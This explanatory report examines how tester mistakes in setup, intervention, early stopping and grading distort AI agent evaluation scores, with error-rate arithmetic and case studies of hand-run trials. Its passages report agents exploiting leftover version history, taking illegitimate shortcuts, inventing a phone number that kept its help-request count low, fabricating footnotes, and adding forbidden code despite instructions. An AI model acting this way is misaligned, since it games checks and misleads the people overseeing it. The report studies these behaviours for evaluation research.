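# Human-tester error in AI agent evaluations: early stopping, setup mistakes and the attribution of failure

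## How a tester's mistake becomes a recorded model failure

In AI agent evaluations, tester error is a choice or mistake by the person running a trial that changes the recorded result for reasons unrelated to what the evaluators want to measure. It can make a model look worse or better than it is.

In a hypothetical case, a tester wants to know whether an AI system can total last quarter's sales. She creates a database account for it but forgets to give that account permission to read the sales table. The system tries two ways to reach the data, is refused both times, and writes a message asking for access while the tester is in a meeting. She returns after ten minutes, sees no total, ends the run and records "fail" in a spreadsheet. A colleague who reads the spreadsheet a month later concludes that the model cannot total sales figures, even though it never had access to them.

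That failure involved several separate parts. The *model* is the language model, which takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a model running in a loop, where it plans, uses tools and acts towards a goal over many steps. The *scaffold* is the software that turns the model into an agent by supplying tools, prompts and memory. The *harness* is the evaluator's infrastructure, which hosts the agent, records what it does and passes the result to a *grader*. The grader, which may be a test program, another language model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. A *run* is one attempt at one task, and the *log* is its full record, from the instructions through every tool call to the grade.

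These meanings are close to those in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), but usage varies, and the word "harness" can be confusing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the scaffold an "agent harness", a run a "trial" and a log a "transcript". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses "harness" for roughly what Kirgis and colleagues call the scaffold.

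Each of these parts affects the score, as does the tester, yet people read the score as a fact about the model. This is a problem of *confounds*, causes that vary along with the one under study, so that the result alone cannot show which cause was responsible. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Comparing the higher figure with a rival model's score under the standard scaffold would credit Claude with 9.5 points that came from the software around it.

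Researchers can deal with a confound by holding the second cause constant. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take illegitimate shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, ran each model in its native scaffold, so model and scaffold changed together. The researchers then reran two of the models in a shared scaffold. GPT-5.4's rate of shortcut-taking rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither shift was distinguishable from zero after the researchers averaged within each experimental setting. The original runs alone could not have shown this. Human testers become a confound in the same way when one person runs model A and another runs model B, or when one person runs A in March and B in June, with three months' more practice.

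### Four points of entry

A tester can change the result of a run by how they set it up, what they do during it, when they stop it, and how they read or record the output. The sales run had tester errors at all four stages.

Setup covers permissions, credentials, tools and model settings. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the independent benchmarking organisation Epoch AI, describes a test that sent the same questions to the same open models through different companies' servers. Some servers rejected requests because too many had arrived, and after up to three retries the test counted the missing answers as wrong. One server never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed identically at all three levels. A few responses ran into a default ten-minute limit. Epoch AI chose the harsh scoring rule to expose the servers' faults and does not normally use it for published results.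 A tester who left the rule in place without noticing would record server faults as model failures.

Missing tools can lower a score, as wrong settings can. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. Careless setup can also raise a model's score. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by previous runs, because the testers had not given each run a clean environment.

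Conduct covers whatever the tester does or fails to do while the agent works, such as giving a hint, correcting the agent, answering a question or missing a request for help. Very similar errors occur in benchmarks where a second language model plays the human. In τ-Bench Airline, the agent under test works as an airline's customer-service clerk and the other model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues found one task in which the simulated customer left the intended path and booked a new flight, one in which it confused the direction of the flight, and one in which it cancelled a booking when it should have asked for a certificate. The grader still compared the agent's actions with an answer key written for the intended conversation. Kirgis and colleagues blame ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, so these faults began in the writing of the task, but a human tester who made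 the same mistakes would affect the result in the same way. A tester's conduct can also turn a failure into a pass. Had the tester in the sales case typed "try the archive table", the agent might have passed, and a spreadsheet that recorded only the verdict would not show the hint.

A *censored run* is one that someone stops before the agent has finished. Its eventual result is unknown, so a tester who writes "fail" is recording an unknown result as a failure. Time limits do this automatically. Kirgis and colleagues point out that where interruptions cause most of the failures on a benchmark, small gains in an agent's efficiency can produce large differences in its score. Flexible stopping can also inflate a model's score, for instance when a tester lets a promising run continue past the limit but stops a hopeless-looking one on time.

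After a run ends, a tester can still misjudge the output. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators on the same 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. For the same finished run of one cancellation request, the benchmark's own scoring returned a fail, a language-model judge returned a pass, and an evaluator that checks the point at which the agent commits to an action returned "premature commitment". Anthropic reports that, on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did, and failed the task as written. None of these evaluators was human, but a tester who has one right answer in mind could make the same mistake, and could also enter the verdict in the wrong row.

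Whether a tester's mistake can be repaired afterwards depends on where it enters the evaluation. If the tester misread a correct answer, a second reader can still find that answer in the log. A missing permission or an early stop leaves no answer in the log. The log may well show that something went wrong (in the sales run it would hold two refusals and an unread request), but only a new run can show what the agent would have done.

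### Faults that belong to the task

Some failures come from mistakes by the task's writer rather than by the agent or the tester. Anthropic gives three examples. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found the problem of a task that asks for a script without giving a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score although the grading required the agent to exceed it. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, whose tasks ask agents to reproduce published research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs, but the evaluators had also switched to a less constrained scaffold, so the increase does not measure the effect of the grading fault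 alone.

A fault in the task affects every tester who runs it, and fixing it means correcting the task and grading every model again. A tester's error affects only the runs in which it was made, so the remedy is to repeat those runs. Anthropic's rule of thumb for strong current models is that a pass rate of zero over many attempts most often indicates a broken task. A pass rate that changes with the tester while the model, scaffold and task stay the same would suggest tester error. Task faults can still distort comparisons even though every model faces the same task. METR's faulty tasks penalised models that followed the instructions and rewarded those that ignored the stated goal.

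A tester's mistake is sometimes hard to distinguish from a fault in the instructions, for example when the same person writes the task and runs it, as often happens in a small firm. A reasonable test is whether another competent tester following the same written instructions would have produced the same failure. If so, the instructions are at fault.

### The arithmetic of a mistaken record

Let p be the true success rate, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if the tester did everything properly. Let e be the share of those would-be successes that tester error turns into recorded failures, and h the share of would-be failures that help or lenient reading turns into recorded passes. A fraction p(1 − e) of all runs then succeeds and keeps its pass, and a fraction (1 − p)h gets a pass it did not earn:

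observed success = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)h

This formula comes from the study of imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and credit the correction they derive from it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In their notation, 1 − e is the judge's sensitivity, the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and 1 − h is its specificity, the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relationship. The formula fits human testers somewhat less well, because a tester may prevent the model from producing the answer that a judge would grade, and p then describes runs that nobody has seen.

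In a hypothetical example, two models are equally good, with p = 0.60, and nobody helps either of them, so h = 0. A careful tester runs the first and loses 5% of its would-be successes. A hasty tester runs the second and loses 25%. The first model scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% and the second scores 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%.

The two models are identical, but tester error makes their scores differ by 12 points. More runs would not remove this gap. With 100 runs per model, a statistician might still attribute it to chance, but with 1,000 it would pass any ordinary test of significance despite being caused by the testers.

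Help and leniency from the tester raise the observed score and can hide these errors. Suppose the hasty tester also gives generous hints, so that h = 0.375. The second model now scores 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.375 = 60%, which matches its true success rate, although 30 of every 100 individual records are wrong. In general, the observed score is too high when the true success rate p is below h/(e + h) and too low when p is above it, so the same tester can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. With e = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the values Lee and colleagues use as their example, the dividing line is 75%. A model that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 66%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 84%.

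Comparisons between two models are more reliable than single scores as long as e and h are the same for both, because the observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by (1 − e − h). If the hasty tester runs both a 60% model and a 50% model, and h is zero again, the models score 45% and 37.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the better model still leads. If the careful tester runs the 50% model instead, it scores 47.5%, which puts it ahead of the 60% model's 45%.

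*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) draws this distinction for language-model judges and reports a case in which the same judge's error rate changed with the agent. In customer-service tasks, the judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignored. A human tester's error rate could well vary in the same way if they find one agent's style easier to follow, though Li's data cover only machine judges.

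If e and h are known, subtracting h from the observed score and dividing the result by (1 − e − h) recovers the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating one pair of error rates and applying it to every model can make a comparison worse, and can even give a confident answer with the wrong sign. The two testers above are a milder example. Correcting both scores with their average error of 0.15 gives 67% and 53%, which widens the spurious gap from 12 points to 14.

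### What a score is supposed to show

Whether any of this counts as error depends on what people use the score to claim. Evaluators distinguish *internal validity*, which is whether high-scoring agents have the ability in question and low-scoring agents lack it, from *external validity*, which is whether the ability shown in the test carries over to the setting where people want to rely on it.

A time limit can threaten internal or external validity, depending on what the evaluation claims. Suppose a tester stops every run at 30 minutes, and an agent that needs 50 scores zero. If the published claim is that the model cannot do the task, the limit has damaged internal validity, because the limit caused the zero. If the claim is only that this model, in this scaffold, does not finish within 30 minutes, the zero is accurate, but external validity is in doubt because a customer may be willing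 to wait an hour. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about a cap on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and concede that the boundary between the two kinds of validity is sometimes fluid.

The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Its estimates ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on the hard version of CORE-Bench, though the low estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The paper recommends testing models across several scaffolds when the claim is about the model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is being measured when the claim is about a finished product. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) states the underlying principle that if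 a measurement changes when only the apparatus changes, the measurement has a validity problem and the result is not evidence of a difference in capability.

When an evaluation is meant to measure what a model can do, the tester's mistakes are measurement errors. But if a firm wants to know how well its own staff will work with an agent, forgotten permissions and unread messages are part of what it needs to measure. The "fail" in the sales spreadsheet would then be a fair verdict on that tester and agent together, and it would be wrong to record it as the model's failure alone.

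## Case reports from trials run by hand

When one person runs one agent on one task, that person's account is usually the main evidence of what happened, and many accounts include little about what the tester did. Three accounts from 2026 have enough detail about setup, help and stopping to separate part of the tester's contribution from the agent's. A fourth describes an agent that succeeded with a person's guidance, so it is relevant to the opposite error of mistaking help for the model's ability.

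### A time limit chosen to match ordinary use

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a trial in which Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave agents three tasks from his own work. The agents had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, write a newsletter article from survey results, and copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter service, and to Epoch AI's website. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task. He wrote that he could have done much more to improve the agents' performance, but he wanted the trial to reflect how he uses AI within his normal working constraints.

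The limit mattered most in the copying task. Ho started with Claude, running as a Chrome extension. Claude clicked the File menu and reported that nothing had opened, although Ho could see the menu. It then failed to select the whole text and began copying it block by block. Ho found this far too slow and restarted the task. On the second attempt, Claude read the page one screenshot at a time, and Ho gave up on it and switched to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent.

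Both of Claude's runs are censored, meaning that they ended before the outcome was known. The first was making progress when Ho ended it and might eventually have produced a copy of the text. Ho usually needs about two hours for the job, so even an agent working at his speed could not have finished in the time he spent on the trial. Although the runs are good evidence that Claude was slow and clumsy in a browser, they reveal little about whether it could finish.

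Atlas failed in a different way from the previous agent. After a false start, it copied the main text into Substack but left out some of the footnotes, did not use Substack's footnote feature and made up the text of the notes it did add. Ho was watching closely by then, because the cursor had hovered over the button that would send the post to more than ten thousand subscribers, and he may have stopped this run too early as well. With more time, Atlas might have added the missing footnotes, but an early stop would not explain the invented text, which was already on the page, and nothing in Ho's account suggests that he caused it.

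The other two tasks also produced finished output that could be judged. Claude Code built a working website, but its economic predictions differed widely from those of the official simulation, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios. Ho sent no corrections because he was testing whether the agent could do this task alone. For the article, by contrast, he gave Claude two rounds of feedback with about forty comments in all. That failure is hard to attribute to a lack of help, because the draft still contained so many small errors after the feedback that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

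One of Ho's setup choices may have hurt the article. He gave Claude links to several recent newsletters and told it to read no others, so that it wouldn't find the version he had already published. This was a sensible precaution, but it also limited the context Claude could gather, and Ho later listed insufficient context about his writing preferences among the reasons for the weak draft. Ho was also the only judge, and his standard was whether he would use the result himself.

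Ho acknowledges that other people might get much more out of the same systems. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to perform as well as it can. But he also cites METR's finding that the tasks agents can complete through a visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, so Claude's trouble in the browser fits a general weakness of agents at the time. The model therefore probably contributed to the failed copying runs, but METR's finding cannot show what a longer run would have produced, and the cause of the recorded failure is unresolved. Ho wanted to know whether he could hand over the job under his usual constraints, so the limit on the run was part of what he wanted to measure.

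Later summaries of a trial can easily leave out what the tester did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten trials of this kind and lists the human role in Ho's trial as "Setup-only", but Ho's own account includes a restart, a change of agent and the forty comments.

### Five interventions and a five-minute timer

The survey accompanies its authors' own trial, the first from a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They kept the coding easy because they were more interested in the certificates, privacy policy, compliance forms and review process required to release a finished app. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and it had a Mac virtual machine along with GitHub,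 Gmail and Apple developer accounts. Success meant a published app. The team also counted how often a person had to step in, and distinguished unavoidable interventions from those that exposed a limitation of the agent.

Setup took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. The team also held two dry runs before the counted run and used them to find and fix several faults in the scaffold. The team stopped the dry runs before submission to spare Apple's reviewers, so these runs could not expose problems in the long wait after submission.

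In the counted run, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. People intervened five times, and the authors hold the agent responsible for one intervention. Their paper gives only three reasons for the other four. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay version of the paper by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, also mentions a login to the developer account, which is apparently the fourth reason.

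| What a person did | The authors' explanation | Cause in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor login dialog | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | Environment |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | A requirement of Apple's | Environment, perhaps with a part for setup |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy requires a person's approval | A rule of the task, so no failure |
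| Restarted OpenClaw's background process after a crash | Infrastructure | Scaffold |
| Suggested that the agent reuse credentials it already had | A limitation of the agent | Model or scaffold, unresolved |

The crash is the most debatable entry, and Kapoor and colleagues describe their decision to excuse it as a judgment call. The process that crashed was part of the scaffold, so the model didn't cause the crash, and no tester's mistake that could have caused it appears in the account. The crash is irrelevant to a claim about what Claude Opus 4.6 can do, but it counts against a claim that Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw can publish an app unattended, because a customer's copy could fail in the same way. The tester still had to notice the crash. The team checked progress once a day, and a less attentive tester could have found a silent agent and recorded a failure.

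The lost credentials are less clearly the model's fault than Kapoor and colleagues' count suggests. The agent could not find the login details the team had given it earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent searched its memory, made no attempt to sign in, and found an access key for Apple's system at the expected place on the machine, which let it resume monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues call this a failure of memory management and say the agent could still authenticate. But a scaffold supplies much of an agent's memory, so the same model might have kept track of the credentials in a different scaffold. Nobody knows whether the agent would have found the key without the suggestion. The suggestion came while the agent was monitoring the review, so it probably mattered less to the app's approval than a hint during submission would have.

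#### What the wait cost

The tester's influence is clearest in the cost. The trial cost about $1,000, including about $25 for development and submission. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check whether Apple had reached a decision. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes, but the team had set the interval to five minutes, which meant 2,880 checks over ten days instead of 480. At the same average price per check, the default interval would have reduced the cost of waiting from about $975 to about $160, although the price of a check may depend on the interval. In the essay, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter interval raised the cost significantly and say they preferred to err towards a generous budget.

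The agent then offset much of that choice's effect. Partway through the wait, without instruction, it began handing the checks to subagents, separate model sessions that carry less accumulated text, and it shortened its daily memory files. The running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. Ten days at $35 an hour would have cost $8,400. If the two rates had held steady, a total of $975 would mean that the expensive phase lasted about eight hours.

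None of this affected whether the agent succeeded, but $1,000 is a misleading price for having this model publish an app, because a spammer who checked once a day would pay far less. Readers can use the published breakdown to correct the figure without a new run.

#### The invented phone number

The agent entered an invented phone number, from a range reserved for fiction, in Apple's review form instead of asking the team for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the fake number only when they later reviewed the logs. Because nobody stepped in, the incident is not among the five interventions.

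Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their own instructions contributed. They had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, though it could pass on obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. They think this may have encouraged the agent to avoid visible requests, even if that meant inventing data. They offer this as a guess, and one run is not enough to test it. The agent did ask for help with its credentials under the same instructions, so the instructions were at most part of the cause.

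The setup may also have contributed. The team lists the virtual machine and accounts it supplied, but no phone number, so the agent had a legitimate reason to ask for one. If it had asked, the team would have faced another judgment call over whether to count the request against the agent or against their own preparation. The agent invented a number instead, which kept its intervention count low. Counting interventions can therefore make an agent look more capable when it hides a gap in the setup than when it reports one.

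Apple's reviewers were also lenient graders. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots contain formatting errors. It still passed under the team's criterion, and because the reviewers raised no objections, the trial did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

### Agents that left their budgets unspent

Ho ended Claude's browser runs himself, whereas two agents in a later CRUX trial declared their work finished with most of their money unspent. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when changes in the data have made TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables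 of data, unreliable. An agent worked on each question without access to the original paper or its findings, and the original authors then graded its manuscript as conference reviewers would. The researchers call this a *shadow evaluation*.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for GPUs. They handled the engineering well, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both manuscripts, giving the personas paper an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The personas agent had spent just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Both could check their balances at any time, and the testers had encouraged them to use what remained.

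Kirgis and colleagues log three interventions during the runs. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. They extended the deadline by 24 hours, so the original limit was five days rather than six. They also asked the agents to rewrite nearly unreadable manuscripts. They mention supplying credentials and setting up the repository too, but treat these as logistics and don't count them as interventions.

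The extension was a small test of whether the deadline had caused the failure. Both agents had submitted drafts that their own automated reviews rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. With the extra day, the personas agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three processors, and the method failed. The TabPFN agent submitted its final draft two hours early, with 59% of its credit left. The extra time evidently did not rescue either paper. But the extension could not test whether a better start would have helped, because both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

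The testers had tried to prevent this. After seeing too little exploration in dry runs, they required 48 hours of it before an agent could begin writing, but they let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The personas agent planned 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agent was responsible for the haste, but the testers had chosen to allow the waiver that made it possible. In the TabPFN case, the task required a paper and gave no option to abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues accept may have pushed the agent towards writing up a negative finding.

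Testers also have not agreed on how to respond when an agent stops early. Kirgis and colleagues quote a note from the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models. According to the note, a person prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out. A tester who sends such prompts could record a different score for the same model than one who ends the run when the agent first says it has finished.

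#### Whether the scaffold was at fault

The repair to OpenClaw made the agent lose context it had built up. Each time the fault appeared, the new code reset the session and pointed the agent back to its project files with a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the resets made little difference, because the two runs showed the same failings and produced papers of similar quality despite having very different numbers of resets. That comparison is weak. The run with more resets scored one point lower, and although a one-point difference means little when the reviewers and topics differ, it does not support the claim that the resets were harmless. Losing context could also plausibly worsen one of the failings that the researchers attribute to the agents, their gradual drift away from instructions.

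The team reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time limit and model budget. If the agent stopped early, an outer loop got a review of the draft from another copy of the model and sent the agent back to work. The run again produced experiments too small to support firm conclusions, no novel contribution and a badly formatted draft. This repeat is better evidence because OpenClaw's fault cannot have caused its failures, and it largely answers the objection that the fault caused the earlier ones.

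The repeat answers the objection for one paper only, and it has other limits. The model changed along with the scaffold, so the run cannot separate their effects. The researchers spent less time preparing Codex than they had spent on OpenClaw. They also describe the result themselves and report no score from the original author. The run also ended differently. GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing. Kirgis and colleagues say this partly explains the small experiments. The agent decided how to divide the money, but the testers had set the cap, and a larger one might have led to a better paper.

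#### Who was judging

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are publicly known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. They warn that this could have affected the design and interpretation of the trial, and that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations when reading the logs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are themselves co-authors of the evaluation.

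Several precautions reduce the concern. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%. When asked whether a stronger scaffold might fix a failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. The researchers have released the reviews and, for the personas paper, the logs. They are withholding the manuscript and detailed logs for the still-unpublished paper, so outsiders cannot yet check the TabPFN run, which had 14 resets.

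The agents' own automated reviews also never recommended acceptance, and they contained many of the same objections as the human reviewers' reports, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the experiments. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the others were much less favourable. Since every manuscript was weak, nobody can tell whether the critical reviewers would have recognised a good one. Even so, tester error is unlikely to explain the failures as a whole. The agents had money and time left, the extension and the request for a rewrite both helped them, and the reviewers complained mainly about judgments the agents had made themselves.

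### A success that depended on guidance

*Can You Train a Computer?*, by the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos (writing as dimitrisp), describes a trial from early 2026 in which a reader could easily have credited the model with the tester's help. Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that works as a simple computer. The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to another place in the program if the result is zero or less. In principle, programs that use only this instruction can carry out any computation. Each pass through the network had to execute one instruction, so that running it in a loop would execute a whole program.

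Both agents received the same prompt. It allowed them to train the network or set its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by hand, but prohibited writing the instruction's logic into the network's code. A solution had to reach 99% accuracy on four groups of tests, including programs for multiplication and square roots.

In the first round, both agents tried training, failed, and took shortcuts. Codex surrounded its network with ordinary code that rounded numbers, fetched values from memory and decided when to jump. The result passed the tests, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have recorded a success. Claude Code used non-standard components and plain Python arithmetic until Papailiopoulos asked whether it was a real transformer. It replied that it was not, rebuilt the network properly, setting the weights by hand instead of training them, and passed within the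 rules.

Kapoor and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, summarise this round as a fully autonomous condition in which both agents failed. In the original account, however, Claude Code produced a legitimate result only after a correction from the tester.

In the second round Papailiopoulos guided both agents towards a trained network. He sent Codex about 26 messages over two sessions, mostly telling it to try a bigger model, train for longer or keep going. He sent Claude Code 22 messages in one long session. In two of them he caught it breaking the rules again, and in others he contributed ideas. He asked why the network treated every possible number as a separate symbol, which required a vocabulary of about 65,000, and suggested breaking numbers into bytes. This reduced the vocabulary to 256, and he considers it arguably the most important reason that the training worked.

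Claude Code's final network correctly predicted all of about 3,700 unseen single steps and more than 99.5% of about 800 test runs of programs it had never trained on. Codex worked for about 36 hours and saved 27 versions, none of which reached the threshold, and it kept adding forbidden code despite explicit instructions to stop. Codex was also attempting a much harder version of the problem. Its network had to handle numbers up to about 8 million in size, while Claude Code's only had to handle values between −128 and 127. According to Papailiopoulos, the errors that caused Codex to fail could not occur in the smaller range.

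He says that as a reviewer he would reject the comparison between the agents as confounded, because the problem scale, session structure and kind of help all differed. He is fairly confident that Codex would have succeeded with the same guidance, but he did not test this. A log of only the number of interventions would have been misleading, because the difference lay in what the messages contained, and the agent that failed received more of them than the one that succeeded.

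The trial shows that a transformer can be trained to execute programs in this way, but it shows less about what Claude Code can do alone. The agent did all the engineering and came up with some useful ideas about the order of training, while an expert supplied the change that probably mattered most. Recording the result as an unaided pass would increase h in the formula for observed success.

### Conclusions from a single trial

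A single success supports a stronger conclusion than a single failure does. The published app shows that an agent of early 2026 could get a simple app through Apple's review with the help that Kapoor and colleagues describe, and later failures would not change that. Claude's abandoned copying job shows only that one agent did not finish within one tester's limit. This asymmetry suits the researchers' aim of finding the upper bound of what agents can do and giving early warning of it. They concede that the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between two agents, so trials like theirs cannot rank models, and that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

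A handful of runs gives only weak evidence about success rates. Suppose the runs of a task are independent and have the same chance of success. At the 95% confidence level, one failure in one run is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%, two failures in two runs with a rate as high as 78%, and five in five with 45%. One success in one run rules out only rates below 5%. Kirgis and colleagues count five runs in their study, including two early pilots without extended reasoning and the repeat in Codex. None produced a paper they considered good enough, but the questions, settings and software differed too much to treat the runs as repeats of the same experiment.

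Those limits apply to the observed success rate. If the tester is like the hasty one in the previous section, who gives no hints but loses a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, an upper limit of 45% on the observed rate means an upper limit of 60% on the true rate.

A well-documented case can still identify a specific cause for someone to test. For Ho's copying job, the test is a run that nobody interrupts. For the phone number case, it is a run whose instructions do not mention counting requests for help. For the personas agent's haste, it is a run with an exploration period that no subagent can waive. Papailiopoulos considered rerunning his trial with the same instructions for both agents, but decided that this would answer a less interesting question. That rerun would have been the direct way to find out whether Codex failed because it lacked the suggestion about bytes.

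## Experiments on when a run is stopped

Ho gave up on Claude's copying job before it could finish, but we can't tell from one abandoned run how often stopping early prevents a success. Other researchers have let agents run far past the usual limits, or have replayed complete runs to see what an earlier stop would have cut off. In nearly all of these experiments a rule or a program ended the run, so they measure the effect of a person's impatience only indirectly.

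### What a stopped run leaves unknown

A censored run is like the record of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. The doctors know that the patient lived at least that long, and recording a death on the last day would be a mistake. Statisticians call such records *right-censored*.

In a hypothetical case, a tester runs one model 20 times on a task. Nine runs succeed, five finish and fail, and the tester stops the other six. The success rate depends on how she counts those six.

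| Treatment of the six stopped runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Drop them | 9 of 14 | 64% |
| Count them as successes | 15 of 20 | 75% |

If all 20 runs had gone to the end, the success rate would have been between 45% and 75%. Dropping the stopped runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the finished ones did. Suppose two of the six stopped runs would have succeeded. The true rate for these runs is then 11 of 20, or 55%. A tester who records all six as failures misses two of the 11 successes, so e in the formula for observed success is 18%.

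The range covers only the uncertainty from stopping runs. Twenty runs are also a small sample, and the 95% confidence intervals for 9 and 15 successes in 20 together span 23% to 91%. More runs would reduce the sampling error, but the 30-point range would remain if the tester kept stopping three runs in ten.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such records. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies its standard methods to agents whose episodes end when they first make a move called a claim. An agent that has made no claim by step 20 is censored there. The researchers plot Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of agents still going at each step. This share is calculated by taking the fraction of agents reaching each step that continue past it, and multiplying the fractions up to that point together. A censored agent counts as still going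 until observation ends, and then drops out of the calculation.

A survival analysis that tracks successes and failures separately assumes that stopped runs would have done as well as the ones that continued. This holds when the cutoff has nothing to do with how a run was going, as with a limit of 20 steps for every agent, but a tester's cutoffs do depend on how a run is going. Suppose that after 30 minutes, six of 20 runs have succeeded, two have failed and 12 are still going. The tester stops six of these, and the other six later produce three successes and three failures. The analysis therefore counts three of the stopped runs as successes and estimates a success rate of 12 in 20, or 60%.

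This assumption is better than dropping the stopped runs, because it compares them only with others that had also lasted 30 minutes. But it would be safe only if the tester had chosen the six at random, and testers stop the runs that look bad. If runs that look bad are in fact more likely to fail, fewer than three of the six would have succeeded and 60% is too high. If the tester mistook careful checking for indecision, 60% could be too low. Statisticians call this problem *informative censoring*. The size of its effect can't be determined from the 20 records alone, as it depends on how many successes come late and how well testers can recognise a run that will fail.

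### Success at larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied late successes by giving agents far more tokens than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used the same scaffold to test three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five sets of tasks. It also included AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity suites, one covering ten models and the other five. In all, the study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

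In the main experiment, each agent attempted each task ten times. When a run's text exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. Agents could submit an effectively unlimited number of answers. In half of the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other half, it received only a neutral acknowledgement. A run also ended if the agent reached its token limit, or if another language model judged that it had submitted the same answer at least three times in a row.

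The table compares the largest budget in common use with the even larger one in the study. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point.

| Suite | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain beyond the usual maximum | Whether the curves flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
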